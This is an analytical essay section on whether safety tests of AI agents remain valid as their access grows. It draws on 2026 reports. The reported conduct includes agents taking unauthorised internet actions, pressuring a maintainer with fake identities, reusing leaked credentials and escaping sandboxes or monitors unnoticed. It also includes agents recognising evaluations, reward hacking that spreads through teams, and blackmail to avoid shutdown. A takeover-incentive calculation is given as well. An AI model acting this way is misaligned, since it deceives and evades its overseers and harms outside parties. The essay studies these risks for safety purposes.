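Like the ARC-AGI-3 tasks, breaking into an unfamiliar network requires testing guesses, remembering what failed and keeping to a plan over many steps. Better memory would probably help an AI with hacking too, but we can't tell from the ARC-AGI-3 results how much. METR's tasks are closer to real computer work, though only two of them involved hacking.

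The choice of cybersecurity test moved GPT-6 Astra's score by about 60 points, more than most changes of scaffold did on ARC-AGI-3. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, its score also fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark that excluded historical vulnerabilities, which might have been in its training data.

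A perfect score also makes later gains hard to measure. A customer's new scaffold can't raise a score of 100%, so it would seem to add nothing even if it made the model far better at attacking real networks. The same improvement could show up on the test where Astra scored 42.4%. Eli and Joel had asked for experiments on dangerous capabilities themselves, because an average gain across ordinary tests might be a poor guide to gains in those capabilities. Such an experiment would have to keep the weights fixed, start from the best setup customers already have, and use tasks the model can't yet complete.

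## Who grants access, when and how far

New tools and scaffolds can help a model achieve more with the access it has, but people usually decide how much access it gets. If they widen access gradually, notice what goes wrong and can withdraw it, they may get the many survivable tries that Barak and Barnett hope for. Barak imagines each of his AI "Bobs" starting in an intern's job and earning the next one. Real models don't always start with so little access. In 2026, testers gave some of them more freedom and fewer safeguards than they have with ordinary customers.

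### Access during tests

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two practice networks built to measure how well AI agents can hack. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI let the agents use the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to find out the most the models could do.

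According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

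The agents didn't have to break out, because AISI had opened the connection itself. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The access stayed the same while the models improved, which is the reverse of the usual worry that a model will be given new tools later. As a result, a permission that had been harmless for years stopped being harmless. On the joint view, either kind of change can make a system dangerous.

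AISI's instructions also contributed to the misbehavior. Nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed another case on the same day, 4 August. Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them without anyone deciding to grant access. The invented name of a practice target matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

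Agents can also pass access to each other. OpenAI reports that its model used a credential that another company's agent had left in public during AISI's test. AISI found that one agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. A tester who checked only the permissions people had given each agent would have missed this access.

Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counts these disclosures as at least the fourth such case in a month. AISI and OpenAI both stress that customers can't get the models in these configurations, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way. They are better evidence that a critical try can happen during testing, because a test with real tools already gives the model access. If Mythos 5 had been able to do harm that nobody could correct, the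 critical try would have happened during a routine evaluation at a safety institute.

Testers who use a weak setup may underestimate what customers can do with the model, as the standard scores on ARC-AGI-3 did, but testing a strong setup on the live internet means taking some of the risk that the test was supposed to measure. AISI's answer is to control network access more finely, monitor evaluations as they run and make testers justify internet access each time. That should keep most of the realism, though an agent that can reach only a few approved sites is not quite in the position of a human attacker.

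### Use inside the company

A developer's own staff usually get a new model before the public does. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release is therefore not enough to ensure safety. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, where most of the danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI can harm the public while only its developer has access to it. Someone might steal the weights, or an employee might secretly misuse the model. The AI might also pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to other computers.

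A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. Like Shevlane and colleagues, METR wants developers to test models before their own staff use them widely. METR also wants developers to forecast dangerous capabilities before training. It notes that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong precautions long before anyone uses their work.

When METR made this argument, it rested mainly on hypothetical cases. A real case followed in 2026, when agents broke loose inside OpenAI. Their targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the main model involved for internal research and never meant to release it, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A safety check tied to the release date would therefore never have taken place.

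*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, telling reporters in September that models inside AI companies often haven't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He added that companies' published evaluations may not represent the settings in which they have used the model. Both of the largest developers have acknowledged part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said its models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Chan said only that missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some incidents.

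These admissions concern tests, and companies may protect everyday work better. When Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, an automated check reviews the agent's actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three examples of actions the check has stopped. In one, Claude tried a mass shutdown of processes that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In another, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

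The billing case shows the problem with stepwise grants on a small scale, since a person chose a narrow step and the agent nearly took a very wide one. The company picked three cases in which its check worked for an announcement, so they can't show how often the check fails. They do show that internal agents attempt such actions in ordinary work.

### How much autonomy users give

After release, users largely decide how much access to grant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on how they do this. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%.

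Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is a reasonable way to supervise coding when mistakes are easy to reverse, but it works less well for payments and emails, which may already have been sent by the time anyone objects.

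The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it harder work, while the product around the model improved. It describes the result as a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

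This supports one part of the view that granted power sets the threshold, because people's habits changed how freely the AI acted, partly independently of its capability. But an overhang also means that autonomy could rise quickly without further training if users' habits or a product's settings changed. The trend in the longest turns is weak evidence about typical use, since the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

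Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls from customers who build their own software on its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and this share was lower for more complex work (67%) than for the simplest tasks (87%). However, Claude classified the calls, and it tended to report human involvement where there was none.

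### A new default for everyone

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans ran in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In this mode, a classifier (a separate AI check) reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

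The company's reason was that people had largely stopped reading the requests. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved certain commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue.

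Anthropic compared the two kinds of check by hiring 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, a plainly dangerous command replaced one of the usual requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

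The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap this large to these factors alone. The gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about asking a person to approve every action, and so do records of real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

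So Anthropic gave its agents more autonomy and probably made the average session safer. But one classifier may miss the same thing in every session, whereas inattentive people make different mistakes at different times. Similarly, deployers who share a setup may all cross a threshold together. Changing the default is also a large step, since it gives agents more autonomy for whole groups of customers on a single day.

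### Dots and Muse

Coding agents mostly affect their users' own files. In late 2026, OpenAI and Meta released personal agents to the public with much broader access, including the ability to browse, send email and buy things.

OpenAI granted access in stages. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) reported that the company was releasing its first browsing agent slowly, for safety. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. According to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses*, it had to ask before making a purchase, needed the user to watch while it sent emails, and refused to make bank transfers. By May 2026, US Pro subscribers could connect their bank accounts, credit cards and investments to ChatGPT, as Gulf News reported in *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*.

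OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each one has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can work around the clock. OpenAI limits Dots to read-only tools for unprompted research, requires the user's approval for purchases, and leaves password changes to the user.

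Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had already released. The day before Dots launched, OpenAI had delayed that model's more capable successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that included unauthorised actions. Delaying the new model while giving the older one much wider access may have been sensible, because OpenAI had more experience with the older one, but much of that experience came from narrower settings.

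More grants soon followed. On 13 November, OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announced a wallet that lets Dots pay for things, at first only for Pro subscribers in the US, who approve each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. It also turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, whose administrators had needed to enable them at the launch nine weeks earlier.

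Meta moved faster, making its agent, Muse, available in the US on 8 September 2026. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the agent runs on Muse Spark, a model Meta had launched earlier that year, and that a second agent, Sentinel, checks that it does nothing the user hasn't approved. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent by 21 October. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

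People bought so much through Muse in its first week that Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits. Zuckerberg mentioned this as a sign of success. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes experience will guide each new grant of access, because the companies loosened a spending limit within days to meet demand, when they could have learned very little about how the agents handle money.

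Some later events fit the hopeful picture better. Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over. That was a serious failure for one person, but Meta can learn from it. TechSpot also reports that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site because the agent didn't identify itself properly. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects more businesses to accept such agents once they have shown they can operate safely. If she is right, other companies will limit how quickly these agents gain access, and neither Meta nor its users will control that limit.

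Employers also decide what an agent can access. SiliconANGLE reports that companies using ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, can restrict its tools or authorise sensitive actions in advance. A worker may then never see an approval request, because an administrator authorised the action months earlier. With so many people each setting part of an agent's access, there may be no one who knows all of it.

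### Whether people notice in time

The stepwise argument needs grants that are gradual, observed and revocable. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 meets these conditions unevenly.

| Setting | Gradual? | Observed? | Revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | No, agents had open internet access from the start | Late, by up to three days | Yes, AISI stopped the runs within an hour of noticing |
| OpenAI's internal research | No, agents took access that nobody had granted | Late, by about a week for the Hugging Face breach | Yes, but only after agents had reached outside systems |
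| Dots and Muse | Fairly gradual in permissions at OpenAI, but fast in number of users at Meta | Partly, since failures reach users and the press | Yes, though some actions can't be undone |
| Released weights | No, anyone can add as much access as they like | Rarely | No |

Observation is the weakest of the three even where a single organisation runs everything. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July incident only after agents had been misbehaving for days, because nobody was watching the evaluation itself in real time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Warnings can also fail to reach the right people within a company. In late May, some OpenAI staff had seen agents going online without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem on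 5 July didn't grasp the wider significance.

Developers see even less of what their customers build. Anthropic can follow a whole session in its own product, Claude Code, but when customers run its models through their own software, it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same agent. If one of the thousand deployers in the earlier example assembled a dangerous setup from harmless-looking steps, the developer might have all the data and still not recognise it.

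### Hosted models and released weights

A *hosted* model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw access. METR points out that taking a model offline ends the risk of outsiders misusing it through the company's service, and that stopping internal use ends the risks of that use. But someone could still steal the weights. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

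Withdrawing access doesn't undo what an agent has already done with it. Meta could disconnect a Muse agent, but the stranger would still have the address. Disconnecting an agent may also fail. In September, TechSpot reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed when another model escaped containment. Cutting off 10 million people with purchases and bookings in progress would also be far more disruptive than withdrawing a test version from a few hundred.

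With *released weights*, which anyone can download, no such power exists, and fixes reach only the people who install them. Users can remove safeguards and connect whatever tools they like, and the developer won't necessarily hear of it. A scaffold that someone invents three years later will work on those copies too. The main remaining limit is the expensive hardware needed to run hundreds of copies of a large model, which gives some protection against careless individuals but not against a well-funded group.

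If a hosted model crosses a danger threshold, its provider may be able to bring it back below the threshold by withdrawing some access. Once a model's weights are released, people can only strengthen the world's defences or control the hardware, and no provider can stop others from copying a dangerous setup that someone has published.

So far, the most capable models have mostly been hosted ones, which gives their developers time. OpenAI expects this to be temporary. It wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face breach. If so, a developer that withholds some kind of access to its hosted model delays the danger but doesn't prevent it. The delay could still be valuable if people use it to repair weak networks.

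### What companies did after the failures

Barak expects failures to happen while they are small enough to survive, and the failures of 2026 were that small. It is less clear whether people learned enough from them. AISI tightened its controls and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. In August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its test machines, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring. A month later, it disclosed another escape and, as Gioino reports, paused training for the second time in three months.

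Barak's critics predicted roughly this pattern, in which companies patch one problem and soon meet the next. They also predicted that commercial pressure would keep companies from stopping, but OpenAI did stop, at least for a while. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that same month, at some cost to its business, but launched Dots the next day.

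## Whether good behaviour under narrow access carries over to wide access

When OpenAI launched Dots, it was counting on GPT-6 Astra to behave about as well with wide access as it had with less. Every later grant of access depends on a similar assumption. If good behaviour carries over, people can tolerate a model crossing a danger threshold months after its tests, because it will probably keep behaving well. Otherwise, the tests are a poor guide to how the model will behave once it crosses the threshold.

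### What changes when takeover is possible

In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the commenter who mentioned the American machine in Australia agreed that a setting where mistakes kill everyone differs from one where they don't, and claimed only that the two may be similar in the respects that matter. Which respects matter depends on the machine. An American car runs well enough in Australia, even with its steering wheel on the wrong side, but a 120-volt American toaster would burn out on Australia's 230-volt supply. An engineer can look up the voltage beforehand, but nobody has a list of the conditions that an AI's good behaviour depends on.

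Another participant said that the incentive changes, because an AI mostly has no reason to attempt a takeover while it can't succeed, but may have one once it could confidently do so. The participant admitted having little to add and suspected that the two sides just had different intuitions.

A small calculation makes the intuition more exact. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at G, loses L if it tries and fails, and gets B if it goes on behaving well. If its chance of success is p, trying is worth more to it than behaving well when:

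pG − (1 − p)L > B, which means p > (B + L) / (G + L)

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at −50 and its ordinary work at 40. It attempts a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 60%. A second AI that values a takeover no more than its ordinary work never attempts one. While the chance is 5%, 20% or 50%, testers can't tell the two apart by their behaviour. Wider access can raise the first AI's chance past 60% without changing its weights.

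This hypothetical AI is unusually patient and good at estimating its chances. The participant who raised the incentive accepted that a real AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, because it expected stronger AIs later. People would then get a warning, but an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation. Another commenter doubted that fixes made after such warnings would be enough. Even an improved monitor might miss a brief thought in which an AI decides not to consider takeover until it can win, and people couldn't repeat the test after that mistake.

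Barak expects covert tendencies to show up early and doesn't believe an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 GPUs. One critic replied that models often look good when developers optimise them a little and get worse when developers optimise them more. Both arguments are about training, but granting a model more access can suddenly increase its opportunities without further training.

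### A sandbox test under suspicion

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Testers can deliberately weaken one and watch whether the model uses the gaps. This takes little effort and shows how the model behaves when it can reach more than it is allowed to use.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before releasing it in November 2026 and found a lower tendency to escape its sandbox, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's August report. The result also matters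 outside the few organisations with access to Mythos, because Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The drop from 39% to 3.1% may overstate the improvement in behaviour. In 96% of cases, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

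Suppose the same share applied in Anthropic's sandbox, and call the model's rate of misbehaviour *a* when it suspects a test and *b* when it doesn't. The measured rate is then:

0.96a + 0.04b = 3.1%

If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, then *b*, the rate when it doesn't, is about 78%. Anthropic would have measured 3.1% in either case. The two organisations ran different tests, so the model may have suspected a test less often in the sandbox, and a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act on it. Still, if a model almost always suspects a test, the results provide very little evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't.

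The comparison with Mythos 5 has a related weakness, because Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Testers could separately examine the transcripts in which the model voices no suspicion, but there would be few of them, and a model may be suspicious without saying so. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing anything down. The best earlier model managed only problems of about six minutes. Noticing that a company's files look fake is presumably easier than solving such problems.

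凤凰网 also reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. In another of AISI's experiments, researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

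The new model seems less inclined to leave a sandbox but better at leaving unnoticed. Its developer therefore has to rely more on its inclinations, which are hard to measure when the model suspects it is being tested.

A model that suspected it was being tested even in most real deployments might keep behaving well there, but only until something convinced it that its access was real. A genuine chance to take over might be more convincing than anything testers could stage.

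### Cheating alone and in a team

Other experiments keep one model fixed and change its surroundings, which avoids comparing two models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 such experiments, with 20,111 agents running on six advanced models. Vaid preregistered all of them, fixing the design and predictions before running them. About four fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

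Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and said to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent therefore had to either fail the faulty test or report it. In some conditions, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

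| What a GPT-5.6 Luna agent had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |

The sentence about acceptance, an ordinary instruction, had a larger effect on cheating than the presence of colleagues, and being in a team didn't cause the 33% cheating rate. When Vaid removed the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated, and when lone agents received it, 30 of 68 did.

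Catching cheats did not reliably stop further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted any cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was shown as accepted.

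Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent started cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%.

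Most importantly for the question of access, the weights never changed. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen a fairly honest model, while a customer who put it in a team with a shared record could have seen almost the opposite. Few people would think of a shared record as a permission, and the thousand deployers in the earlier example might each add one to help their agents cooperate.

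Good behaviour does sometimes carry over. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another experiment from 2026 in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of developers may depend on the setting. Cheating also persisted only in some settings. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

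The agents had the same five tools throughout, and only their information about which conduct the system would accept changed. Cheating could earn them only a pass on an impossible programming test. Giving an agent a payment card might change its behaviour quite differently, or not at all.

### One scaffold, three models

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the general problem as a function:

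B = f(M, S, C)

B is how the deployed system behaves, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold (here including prompts, memory and tools), and C is the context, such as who uses the system and who oversees it. Testing M alone can't determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other uses a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system may catch a dangerous combination that the first misses, and no test of the model alone could distinguish the two systems.

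This argument is sound, but it shows only that behaviour *could* differ between setups with the same weights, not how often it does. To find out, Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three models in four scaffolds and had two coders score them without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. One measure, on a scale from 0 to 2, was how well an answer helped the user check it. A scaffold that explicitly asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every scaffold, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

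Claude was following an instruction, so its higher score is little evidence that scaffolds bring out hidden tendencies. The experiment also involved nothing dangerous. The differences between the models are more useful, because they show that a scaffold that makes one model more careful may do nothing for another. A customer who swaps in a newer model therefore can't assume that the old precautions still work. Standard tests give developers little evidence on this. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 widely used benchmarks and found none that measured whether a model helps users check its answers.

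### From chat to tools

The closest evidence on a change of access comes from Anthropic's training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models, when given tools in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They concluded that the main cause was the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. That training had been good enough for models that people mostly used for chatting, but it didn't carry over to agents.

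They then tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved across three such dilemmas.

| Further training | Rough amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
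| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last row is encouraging. The model was trained on chats in which the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, but it still behaved better when it had the dilemma itself and tools to act with. It also did better in a separate, broader audit than models trained on examples resembling the test. Good behaviour can therefore carry over from chat to tools, even though Claude 4's original training did not achieve this. The difference seems to be what the training teaches. Training on examples very close to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate to nearly zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those examples.

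Adding tools to ordinary safety training also helped, even when the tools were useless for the user's request. This suggests that a developer that expects customers to connect new tools later could include many kinds of tools in training beforehand.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the unfamiliar name made the model fall back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. Businesses often give their assistants new names. If the effect also occurs outside the tests, renaming an assistant could weaken the training meant to make it safe to grant more access, even though nobody would count the new name as a grant of access.

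Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through further training. But a later paper, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), reports that training on synthetic documents like these doesn't protect a model from the wider misalignment that can develop when it learns to cheat on its tasks.

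*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models given character training and then trained further on a set of rules. In chat, they answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests. But in a test with tools, two of them forwarded confidential documents to an outside address. The original model had declined to do so when given the same prompt. These are individual examples rather than rates, but they show that a model can behave well in chat and badly with tools.

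The dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* were all fictional, and the experiments used two older models. Both had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so they couldn't have recognised the scenarios from their training data, which is an advantage over tests of current models. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic calls such evaluations only proxies for real-world misalignment. The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described advanced models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

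### Real access as the only difference

None of these experiments gave a model access with real consequences while keeping everything else fixed. Vaid changed what agents could see, Vishwarupe and colleagues mainly changed the agents' instructions, Kutasov and colleagues changed the weights, and Anthropic's sandbox figures compare different models. In every case, the worst an agent could do was break a rule inside a test.

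Accidents have come closer to varying real access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests, after a setup mistake like the one in Irregular's test of OpenAI's models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. For the incentive argument, what the AI believes about its access matters at least as much as the access itself, and these models had been told they were in a simulation without real access. The incidents therefore can't show how the models would have behaved if they had known their access was real.

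A company could run a better experiment during an ordinary launch. It could randomly give half of the volunteers' agents a spending limit of $50 and the other half $500, keep the weights, scaffold and instructions the same, and count how often each half broke the rules. Real purchases would also give the agents less reason to suspect a test. Current launches don't assign access randomly. The Pro subscribers who got the Dots wallet first probably use their agents differently from other customers, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the wallet.

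Such trials could cover any step whose failure people can survive, and a series of them would show whether good behaviour usually continues or sometimes fails as access grows. They can't cover the step at which an AI first becomes able to take over, because giving a group that access would itself be the critical try.

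## Whether a test result can be kept valid as access grows

People will have to use test results obtained under narrower access to decide whether to grant the most dangerous kinds of access. They need to know how much additional access those results cover and when the results are no longer valid. A developer can leave a safety margin for later improvements, approve a model only under stated conditions, restrict what it can access, or revoke access after problems start.

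### How much room to leave

A *safety margin* is the distance that testers leave between a tested result and a danger threshold, to allow for later improvements. Call the tested result r, the threshold T, and the largest factor by which later tools and scaffolds could multiply performance g. The test stays valid as long as:

r × g < T

In the invented example, the threshold was 10, the tested setup scored 2, and the two later additions could multiply that score by a factor g of up to 12. To rule out a crossing, testers would have had to require a score below 10/12, or about 0.83. The bare model scores 1, so it would have failed even without tools. If the two additions overlap so much that only the larger counts, g is 4, any score below 2.5 is safe, and the model passes with its score of 2. Whether the model passes depends on g, which testers have to estimate before anyone has built the additions.

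Margins also shrink over time. If enhancements double performance every d months, a b-fold margin lasts d × log₂(b) months. A sixfold margin would last about 15 months if performance doubled every six months, but only about five months if it doubled every two.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped its fixed sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. The company also changed the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated post-training enhancements to six months of them or a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of testing well.

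The body of Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) includes neither the sixfold margin nor the six-month trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and its riskier internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

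Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a safety buffer but gives no figure for it. Google sets "alert thresholds" intended to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next assessment. Its testers try to give the model the scaffolding and computing power that later systems built on it will probably have. After the first release, Google checks for material changes in capability when it finishes another round of training.

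OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI confirmed in May 2026 that it remains the foundation of the company's approach. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available at the time and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The framework also has the most direct trigger of the three for a change of access. It covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including major new features, if they mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

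| Company | Allowance for later improvements | What starts a new assessment | If a customer adds a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed margin | The calendar, a much more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | Nothing specific before the next report |
| Google | A buffer of unstated size, and tests with likely scaffolds | A new model, or a later version with materially greater capability | Nothing automatic, though monitoring may prompt a review |
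| OpenAI | Tests with the best current scaffolds, read as a lower bound | A new model, or a significant change in OpenAI's own deployment | Nothing automatic, though better scaffolds may prompt a review |

The launch of Dots seems to fit OpenAI's trigger, since it gave an already released model much wider access. But OpenAI itself decides whether an earlier assessment still applies. And none of the three companies has promised to retest a model when a customer's programmer connects it to a payment system.

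One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, combines access with capability. A system reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for acting on its own and deceiving people. A model could reach the threshold by being promoted, without becoming more capable, just as Barak's Bob rises from intern to mayor.

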